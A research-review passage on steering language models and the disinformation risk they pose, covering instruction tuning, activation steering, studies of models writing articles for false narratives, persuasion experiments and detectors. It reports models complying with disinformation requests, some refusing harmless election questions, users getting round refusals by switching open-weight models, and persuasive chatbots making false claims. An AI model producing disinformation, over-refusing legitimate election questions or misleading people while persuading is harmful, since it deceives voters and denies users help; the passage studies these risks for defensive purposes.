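According to the same interview, neutral headlines led to more varied and less consistent stories than extreme ones did. A neutral headline doesn't indicate which side to take, so GPT-3 picked one at random, much as GPT-2 did with an ambiguous opening. When the prompt made the side clear, GPT-3 usually kept to it. Lohn and Musser's conference slides, *Disinformation at Scale*, include examples of GPT-3 arguing both for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. These are selected results, so they show that GPT-3 could argue either side but not how often it succeeded.

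Long texts still needed human editors. In an article about a protest in Washington in June 2020, GPT-3 called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump", and someone had to catch the mistake before the article went to colleagues for a test. Paragraphs could also fail to connect. People also wrote the prompts for the wedging task and selected the messages for the survey. Musser said the best results came from a person and a model taking quick turns. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Russian troll factory.

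### Training a model to follow requests

The GPT-3 that CSET tested was still a program for continuing documents. Given the sentence "Write a one-star review of a café", such a model may add a second writing exercise, because on the web a sentence like that often belongs to a list of exercises. Instruction tuning corrects this. Developers collect many requests, pair each with a good response y, and train the model further with the loss

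L = −∑ log p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, request)

This is CTRL's loss with a request in place of the code. CTRL has a fixed list of codes, but requests in ordinary language can combine any number of conditions, and a model trained on enough different requests can also handle new ones. The chain could therefore specify the town, the dish, the complaint and the reviewer's age in one sentence, although no label existed for that combination.

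Most developers add a second round, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe it as a control loop. People compare or rate the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. The reward model has the same job as PPLM's attribute model. Developers usually also penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, as PPLM does. If r(x) is the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

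p*(x | request) ∝ p(x | request) · exp(r(x) / β)

With r(x) = log p(a | x) and β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, which is also PPLM's starting point. Lowering β has the same effect as raising the exponent on the classifier's score. PPLM repeats its correction at every token, whereas a developer makes the correction once during training, and every later user benefits. The developer also chooses the property and can use the same training to teach the model which requests to decline.

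Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested whether the older steering methods still improve on a plain request. They ran several of these methods on models with about 7 billion parameters, and three crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for one of the models, Mistral 7B.

| Method | Positive sentiment | World-news topic | Sensational style |
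|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 |
| Plain request | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 |
| Request with two examples | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 |
| FUDGE | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 |
| DExperts | 7.39 (before instruction tuning) | 7.20 | 6.91 |
| No steering | 7.26 (before instruction tuning) | 6.79 | 7.08 |

The plain request matched the human writer, who was one of the researchers, and needed no classifier, training data or second model. The margins were small, with less than a point between the best method and no steering on sentiment. Nobody had tuned the wording of the requests. The test did not include PPLM or CTRL, but they probably would not have done better, since FUDGE had beaten PPLM on topics and DExperts had beaten both on sentiment. PPLM and CTRL fell out of use mainly because a plain request now achieves the same aim with fewer resources.

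Requests worked less well when they involved counting. The model produced exactly one sentence in 88 per cent of cases when asked to, but exactly ten words in only 14 per cent, and it never produced a text with exactly two verbs. This weakness would matter little to a campaign, which seldom needs an exact word count, and larger models probably count better.

### Cheap fine-tuning of downloaded models

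An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Fine-tuning such a model used to mean adjusting and storing all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction to each of selected weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 2, B is 4,096 by 2 and A is 2 by 4,096, so together they contain 16,384 numbers, about 0.1 per cent as many. The user can keep several corrections on disk and swap them, much as PPLM's users could swap attribute models.

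Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used rank 2 to make models write about chosen concepts such as a colour or a vegetable. Training took 30 steps on 400 sentences per concept, which another language model had written. A lack of existing texts for a new narrative is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2019.

Fine-tuning and prompting both worked well for adding a concept to a text, but less well for keeping something out, in this case toxic language. A prompt is therefore enough for most campaigns, and fine-tuning is worth the effort mainly when a style, such as the idiom of a regional forum, has to persist over thousands of texts.

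### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Activation steering is the closest living relative of PPLM. As a Transformer processes a token, each layer passes on a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Activation steering adds a fixed list v, the steering vector, at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The simplest recipe for v starts with two sets of texts, one with the wanted attribute and one without. The program runs both through the model, averages the hidden states for each set and subtracts:

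v = mean(h with the attribute) − mean(h without it)

The effect is easiest to see at the last layer, where the score of token i is roughly uᵢ = wᵢ · h, and wᵢ is a list of numbers specific to that token. Adding αv to h changes the score by α(wᵢ · v), so the softmax multiplies the token's probability by exp(α(wᵢ · v)), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Here are invented values for a model that has written "The chicken was" and is being steered with a vector for complaints.

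| Next word | Unsteered | wᵢ · v | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| dry | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Like activation steering, PPLM and DExperts multiply the original probabilities by a factor that favours the attribute. But PPLM works out a new direction at every token, while activation steering does so once, beforehand, and then needs only one addition per layer. This saves computation, but the vector stays the same whatever the text is about. The program usually adds the vector at an earlier layer, so later layers transform the change in ways that the simple formula doesn't capture.

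In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to character traits and called the results persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait and then computes the vector automatically, again as a difference between two averages. Developers can use the vector to detect a trait or produce it, and a negative α can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and found that they could combine them.

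Too large an α spoils the text, as too large a step did in PPLM. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes the resulting text as less fluent and repetitive, with high perplexity. Like PPLM's two safeguards, its remedies are meant to prevent this: they rescale the altered state to its original length and limit how far it can move along v. Careful design can keep the damage low. With one variant in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model stayed within about three points of its normal score on a broad test of knowledge.

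The largest comparison so far favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two instruction-tuned models from Google, with up to 500 target concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The table shows changes from the unsteered smaller model. The last column averages results in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

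| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, a learned form of activation steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR put more of the concept into the text than the prompt did, but the text followed the instruction less well. When a wider set of side effects was measured, including changes in reasoning, bias and truthfulness, no activation steering method steered more strongly than the prompt without doing more harm. The plain difference between averages was the weakest method in the table. This does not necessarily count against persona vectors, because a broad trait may be easier to capture than the narrow concepts tested here.

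Macocco and colleagues also found that activation steering was far less effective on instruction-tuned models than on the same models before instruction tuning. They tried three fairly simple methods, but A-PSR's results suggest that learned methods overcome some of the resistance.

Activation steering lets a user set the strength of the steering with a number, such as an α of 0.5 or 2, while a prompt has no equally exact way to ask for a review that is twice as angry. Researchers who study or correct a model's character have good reason to want this control. A disinformation campaign has much less reason, because it would need access to the model's internals to get a tone or topic it could have requested in a sentence. Like a sentiment classifier, a vector for hostility also doesn't specify the target.

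### Ten models and twenty false narratives

Users now control generated text mainly through requests. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues made the first systematic study of how models respond when the request is for disinformation. They took 20 false narratives from professional fact-checkers, on subjects such as health, elections and the war in Ukraine. One was that the European Union plans to force its citizens to eat insects. Ten models each wrote six news articles per narrative, 1,200 in all, three from the narrative's title alone and three from the title and a paragraph of background. The team had first tried models without instruction tuning but found them too erratic to use.

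Two members of the team read each of the 840 texts from seven of the models and rated how well it was written, how much it looked like news, how much it supported or rejected the narrative, and whether it added plausible arguments. Only GPT-4 rated the other 360.

Six of the seven models that people rated tended to produce texts supporting the narratives; the exception was Falcon, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Among three versions of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the larger ones produced texts that looked more like news, supported the narrative more strongly and included more new arguments. The models' texts argued against notorious health hoaxes more often than against regional stories, possibly because the training data contained few rebuttals of the latter. Some texts gave arguments for both sides, so a disinformation campaign could not have used them.

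The best evidence on precision comes from adding a paragraph of background to the request. This made the texts more supportive of the narrative, with fewer objections to it, and the models repeated the arguments supplied and invented fewer of their own. By 2023 a user could therefore choose the arguments of a whole article by writing them into the request, whereas Schiller and colleagues had needed millions of labelled sentences to choose the aspect of a one-sentence argument.

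Refusals and warnings were rare, and they varied greatly from one model to another.

| Model | Open weights | Refusals out of 120 | Articles with a warning | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | No | 3 | 12 | People |
| GPT-3, largest version | No | 0 | 0 | People |
| Falcon | Yes | 35 | 11 | People |
| Vicuna | Yes | 0 | 0 | People |
| GPT-4 | No | 1 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | 42 | 24 | GPT-4 |
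| Mistral | Yes | 0 | 3 | GPT-4 |

Of the 840 texts that people read, 779 (93 per cent) contained neither a refusal nor a warning. That figure includes barely coherent articles from weak models, so it doesn't measure how many texts were usable. GPT-4's ratings are only a rough guide, because it found warnings in 52 of Falcon's texts, while people found them in 11, and it missed half of the refusals.

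Vykopal and colleagues estimated that generating all 1,200 articles with ChatGPT would have cost about $10, or less than a cent each. Two years earlier, Lohn and Musser had estimated the cost of a single 30-token GPT-3 message at about two cents, including hardware rental.

### Tailored articles and election operations

In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, some of the same researchers repeated the exercise and also asked for articles tailored to an audience (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024). They gave six models six false narratives to write about. Some requests named no particular audience, and the rest asked for an article that would appeal to one of seven broad groups, such as parents, students, rural residents or European conservatives. Three language models scored the tailoring in the resulting 2,268 texts from 0 to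 3. On a sample of 109 texts, their average score correlated well (0.76) with the average from five human readers.

Every model except Falcon, which was outdated by then, mostly produced articles that suited the intended group. Tailoring worked best for European conservatives and least well for students and city dwellers. The scores measure whether an article addresses its audience, which it can do without convincing anyone.

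Except for Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, the models mostly supported the narratives they received. Gemma 2 refused about 66 per cent of the requests. Falcon refused 7 per cent, Llama 3.1 refused 5 per cent, and GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo refused about 1 per cent each. Vicuna again refused none. The researchers also looked for leftover text that an editor would have to remove, such as stray code or unfilled placeholders. They found it in about 2 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 9 or 10 per cent of Vicuna's and Mistral Nemo's.

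At least 97 per cent of GPT-4o's texts had neither a refusal nor debris. Even if a quarter of those took the wrong side or contained an embarrassing error, about 73 per cent of all the texts would be usable, nearly three times the average break-even point of 25 per cent in Musser's cost model. The quarter is a guess, but the usable share would still exceed the break-even point if the true fraction were much higher.

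Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models on a whole operation, with 2,200 requests for news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts about the articles and replies to the posts. The requests involved false claims about British members of parliament and false voting information for particular areas, since poor local knowledge had been a weakness of earlier operations. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, and were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing point of view. A refusal rate can therefore mislead, because a model that avoids every mention of an election will look safe in such a test but be of little help to voters.

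### What a model can write and what it will write

A refusal reflects a developer's decision and is almost no evidence of what the model could write. Gemma 2 could probably have written most of the articles it declined, since Google's training had made it fluent at similar work. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and those in use in late 2026 write considerably better. The results are therefore best read as a lower limit on what a current model can do. They are a poor guide to which requests it will refuse, because developers revisit their rules with each release.

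Those rules can also change between releases. In a preliminary run in March 2023, Vykopal and colleagues found refusals or warnings in 25 of ChatGPT's 120 texts. Later that year they found 15. They suspected that OpenAI had trained the model further in the meantime. A company that runs its own model can tighten or loosen the rules for all users at once, and can close the account of someone who misuses the model. Such safeguards are imperfect everywhere, and they are weakest where the user controls the model.

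The developer of an open-weight model sets only its initial behaviour. A downloaded copy keeps behaving as it did on the day of the download unless the user fine-tunes it. As Zugecova and colleagues note, no authority can effectively monitor how people use such models. Users often wouldn't need to fine-tune a model, because they could switch to another. Falcon, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral were all available for download in 2023, and a campaign that got refusals from Falcon and Llama 2 could have used Vicuna or Mistral instead. Williams and colleagues ran several of their models in compressed form on their own machines, partly because they expected many operations to do the same.

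## Do readers trust machine-written disinformation, and does it change their minds?

In the cost model, a text is usable if a campaign could publish it, but its effect depends on its readers. Researchers have measured readers' reactions by asking them whether a person or a machine wrote the text, whether it is credible, or what they think about its subject after reading it. A reader's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others. For example, a diner may guess that a program wrote a review of a local café and still believe its claim that the kitchen is dirty. Another may believe that a customer wrote the same review and find it credible, but still book a table because she likes the soup.

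### Taking the text for human work

The best-known test of whether readers can spot machine-written news is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 short news articles and had models of several sizes write a text of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy was the share of correct answers among those that chose either human or machine, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

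Readers correctly judged whether an article was machine-written 86 per cent of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76 per cent for the smallest ordinary one and 52 per cent for the full GPT-3. A program selected the articles, so nobody picked out the best ones. With longer articles of about 500 words, readers still scored 52 per cent on GPT-3, compared with 88 per cent on the bad model.

Only 12 per cent of answers were correct for the most deceptive article, which described a coming split in the United Methodist Church. The article said the Evangelical United Brethren left the denomination in 1968, when in fact they merged into it that year. Readers can recognise an error like this as a sign of machine writing only if they already know the facts.

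Text from earlier models was easier to recognise. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) lists accuracies of at best 71.4 per cent for trained evaluators reading text from GPT-2's second-largest version and 62 per cent for readers of text from the largest. Training people to recognise GPT-3's text raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

Social media posts give readers even fewer clues about who wrote them. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users on 11 subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccines and climate change. Participants called 63 per cent of the tweets human whether a person or GPT-3 had written them, so their answers gave no information about the author. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could tell the two apart fell from about 2.7 before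 the test to 1.7 after it.

Today's models write better than GPT-3, so unaided readers are unlikely to be better at recognizing machine-written text now. But seeming human-written isn't enough to make propaganda convincing, since plenty of people don't believe propaganda written by humans.

### Finding the text credible

Zellers and colleagues ran an early test of credibility with Grover, the news generator with fields for outlet and headline. They compared four groups of 100 articles: human-written news, Grover's versions of that news, articles from known propaganda websites, and Grover's versions of those. Three crowd workers rated each article's style, content and overall trustworthiness, with 3 as the top score. Grover's versions of the propaganda averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals, a statistically significant difference. Its versions of the real news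 scored lower than the originals.

The wording of the question limits what we can conclude from this result. Raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which Zellers and colleagues say emphasises style. Grover had learned to write from 5,000 news sites, so it may have just given crudely written propaganda a more professional tone. Its articles also did not reliably pass for human work. In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), crowd workers in the test of Grover correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a news article 76.4 per cent of the time. Text that sounds trustworthy to some readers can therefore still seem artificial to others who have been asked to look for machine writing.

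Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain expanded the North Korean cargo ship test described earlier into three experiments with Miles Brundage of OpenAI. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), they conclude that people largely cannot distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones. In the first experiment, about 500 people for each of three model sizes read either the original *New York Times* story or a generated continuation of its opening, then rated its credibility on a four-point scale. The researchers had discarded the least credible continuations, including one that turned into a recipe for a green Easter cake, because they wanted to imitate an operator with good English and time to choose.

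Their third experiment removed that human help. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a short program deleted advertisements, newsletter invitations and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model then each read a different story. According to the study's appendix, the smallest model's credibility ratings differed sharply from those of the two larger ones, but roughly doubling the size from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made no detectable difference. With so few readers, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

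Kreps and McCain report in a Brookings article that readers noticed errors of grammar and fact in generated stories but still concluded that the stories were authentic. One GPT-2 story in the second experiment, about migrants at the Mexican border, ended with a meeting held by the president of Ukraine. Respondents who had a college degree or read news online every day were less credulous in general.

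Spitale and colleagues asked participants whether each tweet was true. They rejected 92 per cent of the false tweets written by people and 89 per cent of the false ones written by GPT-3. They accepted 72 per cent of the true tweets written by people and 84 per cent of those written by GPT-3. Participants were thus more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets in both cases, perhaps because those were easier to read, but the gap was 12 percentage points for true tweets and 3 for false ones.

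For the false tweets, it means readers accepted 11 in 100 rather than 8. The human tweets were a random sample from ordinary users, and a professional propagandist might have written better ones. The participants knew they were taking a quiz on disinformation and would get a score, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed.

### Agreeing with it afterwards

In the experiments by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, reading GPT-2's stories did little to change people's policy views, whether or not they found the stories credible. In the second experiment, some of the migrant stories carried a warning that they might contain false information. Republicans who saw the warning may have doubted the story, but they supported a border wall just as strongly as before, and Democrats opposed it whatever they had read.

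GPT-3 seemed far more persuasive in CSET's survey a year later. Respondents read five short messages, written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers, about either sanctions on China or the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read messages against them. The doubling alone gives little indication of how many people changed their minds, because it could be a rise from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80. CSET used the survey to show that a person working with GPT-3 could shift opinion, but this does not establish that GPT-3 was more persuasive than a person working alone.

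The messages were also arguments more than lies. One example in the slides by Lohn and Musser calls sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make China less willing to cooperate on climate change. Someone could sincerely hold that opinion, so a covert campaign using the message would mainly be deceiving readers about who was expressing it.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the experiment that best matches the work of a real campaign. They started with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all.

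In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said how far they agreed with a one-sentence thesis on each of six topics. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person read articles on two of the topics and answered about the other four without reading anything. The answers given without reading served as the control.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
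|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that did not make the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The researchers edited the prompts by correcting the English of the example articles and replacing the extract from the original propaganda with their own clear statement of the thesis. With either this editing or the removal of the two stray articles, the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

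The last figure, which puts the machine ahead, is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues identified the best article on each topic by how many respondents agreed after reading it, so their choice partly reflected chance. If readers were spread evenly over the 42 articles, each article had about 390 readers and its result had a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The highest of three equally good articles would then score about 2 points above their true average by chance, which is about a third of the 6.3-point gain from choosing the best. A propagandist would also have to choose before publication, by personal judgement or by paying a test audience.

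One study found almost no effect on opinion, while another found that agreement nearly doubled. This is partly because they covered different topics. Most Americans already had a view on immigration in 2019, but few could have known much about Saudi money for the border wall. People who read an article making an unfamiliar claim and then answer a question about it may be repeating what the article said. The rest of the difference comes from the purpose of the texts, since GPT-2 was used only to continue a news story, while GPT-3 was used to argue a thesis.

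Some readers agreed with the original propaganda without finding it trustworthy. 47.4 per cent agreed with its thesis, but only 38.7 per cent found it trustworthy. Readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals on trustworthiness and writing style.

Machine-written messages can also move longer-standing opinions, sometimes by strengthening them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which policy messages written by people and AI were similarly persuasive. The effects were strongest among readers who already supported the policy. That would suit some disinformation operations. Kreps and McCain note that Russia's Internet Research Agency was trying to entrench attitudes in 2016 rather than reverse them.

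### What control adds

In the propaganda experiment, two of GPT-3's 18 articles were on the right subject but failed to make the campaign's point. Removing them raised average agreement by 2.1 points, so they must have scored about 19 points below the other articles on their topics (2.1 × 18 / 2 = 18.9). GPT-3's articles as a whole had raised agreement by 19.1 points over reading nothing, so these two had about the same effect as no article. Two articles are weak evidence for a general rule, but the gap fits the cost model's assumption that an operator has to discard such texts.

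Even when a model reliably argues the required side, more control might make the argument more effective. The largest study of this question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested conversations with chatbots. It had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade them of a set position, such as a particular policy on housing or immigration. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

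| Change | Extra persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of just persuasion | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 |
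| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The reward model is similar to the ranking step in PPLM. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed. The controlled attribute was persuasion, measured on real people, whereas PPLM had used word lists and film reviews.

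With this addition, an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Once the reward model exists, the method needs no cooperation from a large AI company. But building the reward model takes tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings, which few covert operations could collect unnoticed.

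A plain instruction achieved about as much. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points on average, and models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. More refined persuasion techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

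Personalisation, the form of control that has caused the most public concern, added little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. But a model in conversation already adapts to what the other person says, so a profile may help less there than in an article.

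### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers', judged 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims across all conversations to be more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation on average under that instruction, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

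The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open-weight model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims and was slightly less persuasive, although the difference in persuasion was not significant. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the false ones separately did not improve the prediction. The false claims seem to be a by-product of a model making more factual claims than its knowledge can support.

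When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a conversation had 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation in the study.

A disinformation campaign can tolerate these errors more easily than an honest one. But they are mostly the model's own mistakes on policy questions where either side can make a fair case, whereas a campaign often wants people to believe a particular falsehood. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) addresses that case more directly, finding that models told to argue for conspiracy theories can persuade people to believe them. The paper also cites evidence that people are less gullible than most of us assume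 and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If so, a model's advantage is that it can make a strong-looking case for a false claim, provided there is enough material available to build that case.

### From a survey to a campaign

All these experiments tested people who had agreed to take part, whereas readers outside a study scroll past most of what they see. Goldstein and colleagues excluded respondents who failed attention checks, and participants in the study by Spitale and colleagues spent 20 to 29 seconds on each tweet. *Generative propaganda* took its articles from a state-backed campaign's own website but still measured their effect in a survey.

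Participants in the chatbot study could leave after two exchanges for the same pay, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues still consider attention the most important practical limit, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI outside a study.

Most campaign material is not a conversation. The same study also tested messages of about 200 words for comparison. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o (2.94 points) and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5 (3.60 points). The messages alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points, a substantial effect for one minute's reading. A fake account would need to keep a stranger talking to get the additional effect of conversation.

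It would also need the stranger's trust. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports another experiment, in which a chatbot shifted people's opinions of their less-preferred candidate by roughly 10 points. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* argues that such results depend on people believing what models tell them, and that this belief may fade if models prove unreliable. A covert account has only its profile and past posts to draw on, not the reputation of a well-known chatbot. The tweet experiment left out profiles and past posts, which could make a message more or less believable.

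The effect also fades. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift, which is unusually good evidence that some of the change lasts. The researchers in the propaganda experiment could not have run a fair follow-up, because they told respondents at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false.

### Small effects on many readers

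Spitale and colleagues argue that the difference between 8 and 11 per cent matters because, with a large number of posts, even small differences in effectiveness can have a substantial impact on public health. The arithmetic supports this. If people read false tweets 10 million times, an extra 3 percentage points means 300,000 more occasions on which somebody accepts a false claim.

The difficulty is in getting the 10 million readings. Let N be the size of the audience, r the share who actually read a text, e the effect on those who do, and d the share of the effect that lasts. The number of people whose view has changed at the end is then

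N · r · e · d

Suppose 1 per cent of a million voters read an article of GPT-3's propaganda, which had a 19-point effect, and 40 per cent of that effect lasts a month, as in the chatbot study. Then 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.19 × 0.4 = 760 people would still be persuaded after a month. The original human-written propaganda, with its 23-point effect, would have persuaded 920. The 1 per cent reach is invented, and the other two numbers come from different kinds of experiment, but the comparison holds for any reach. GPT-3 was no more persuasive per reader than the human writers, so using it helps only if its cheaper output reaches a larger share of voters.

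Publishing more articles does not raise r proportionally, because the articles compete for the same readers' time and need accounts or websites that people see. Ten times as many posts from accounts with no followers still have almost no readers.

Repetition could make up for some of this. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that a model can produce many articles that repeat one narrative in different words, which may look like they come from independent sources. Their experiment measured the effect of a single article. For the argument from scale to hold, a tenth article would have to persuade readers more than the first nine already had, and the combined effect would have to last after opponents replied, possibly using the same models. Neither condition is implausible. The effect would also matter more in a close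 vote, though 760 people can decide a local election but rarely a national one.

The conditions for changing minds are easier to meet in commerce than in politics. People who read restaurant reviews have sought them out, probably have no firm opinion of an unfamiliar café, and will choose where to eat that same evening. A restaurant chain that posts fake complaints doesn't need their effect to last a month or survive a public debate. A political operation has to reach readers who weren't looking for its message, on a subject where many have already taken sides, and the effect has to last until they vote.

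## Can steered text be detected?

Readers do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a recent model wrote a text. Programs called detectors estimate this from properties that readers don't notice. Some measure how probable the text is under a language model, others learn from labelled examples, and others look for a hidden mark that a developer added during sampling. They all work better on long texts than on short ones, which makes it harder to find campaigns on social media, where posts are often short. Steering can also make detection harder if it changes the traces that a detector relies on.

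### Measuring how probable a text is

The simplest detectors use a language model to calculate a text's perplexity, which is usually lower for generated text because top-k and nucleus sampling never pick the least probable tokens. For example, a diner might write that the soup tasted of pennies, but a model would seldom generate "pennies" there.

Several detectors refine this idea. GLTR colours each word by its rank among a model's predictions, so a person can see whether too many are predictable. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks how much its probability falls. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under one model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first, which helps when an unusual subject would make any text look improbable.

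Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, worked out why such traces are hard to avoid. Suppose that a generator uses nucleus sampling with a threshold p. If human writing followed the model's probabilities exactly, the chance that all n tokens of a human text fell inside the nucleus would be

pⁿ

With p = 0.96, the chance that a human-written text contains no token from the tail is 44 per cent for a 20-token post but 0.03 per cent for a 200-token article. A long text with no token from the tail is therefore almost certainly machine-written, while a short one could easily be human.

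Sampling without a cut-off leaves a different trace. In training, a model only continues human text, but when it generates an article, it continues its own text, including its odd choices. Zellers and colleagues found that articles sampled without a cut-off had higher perplexity than human articles, and that the gap grew with length.

### Classifiers, and Grover as its own detector

A classifier can learn to tell machine-written text from human writing by training on examples of both. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, it built such a classifier from RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. OpenAI trained the classifier on 250,000 documents from GPT-2's training collection and an equal number of texts generated by GPT-2.

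Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a classifier by adding a single layer that uses its internal state at the end of an article to label the article "human" or "machine". They trained it and several other models on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 by Grover, then tested them on 8,000 more. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When the machine-written articles came from the largest Grover, the classifier built from that same model was right 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for Google's BERT-Large, the best of the other models.

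Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover is the best detector because it has learned which words fall in the low-probability tail of its own distribution, and so can detect whether that tail was cut off during generation. Accuracy also depended on model size. The smallest Grover detected text from the largest with 70.1 per cent accuracy, while the largest detected text from the smallest with 99.8 per cent. Zellers and colleagues used these results to argue for releasing generators, since defenders without a copy would lose the best detector.

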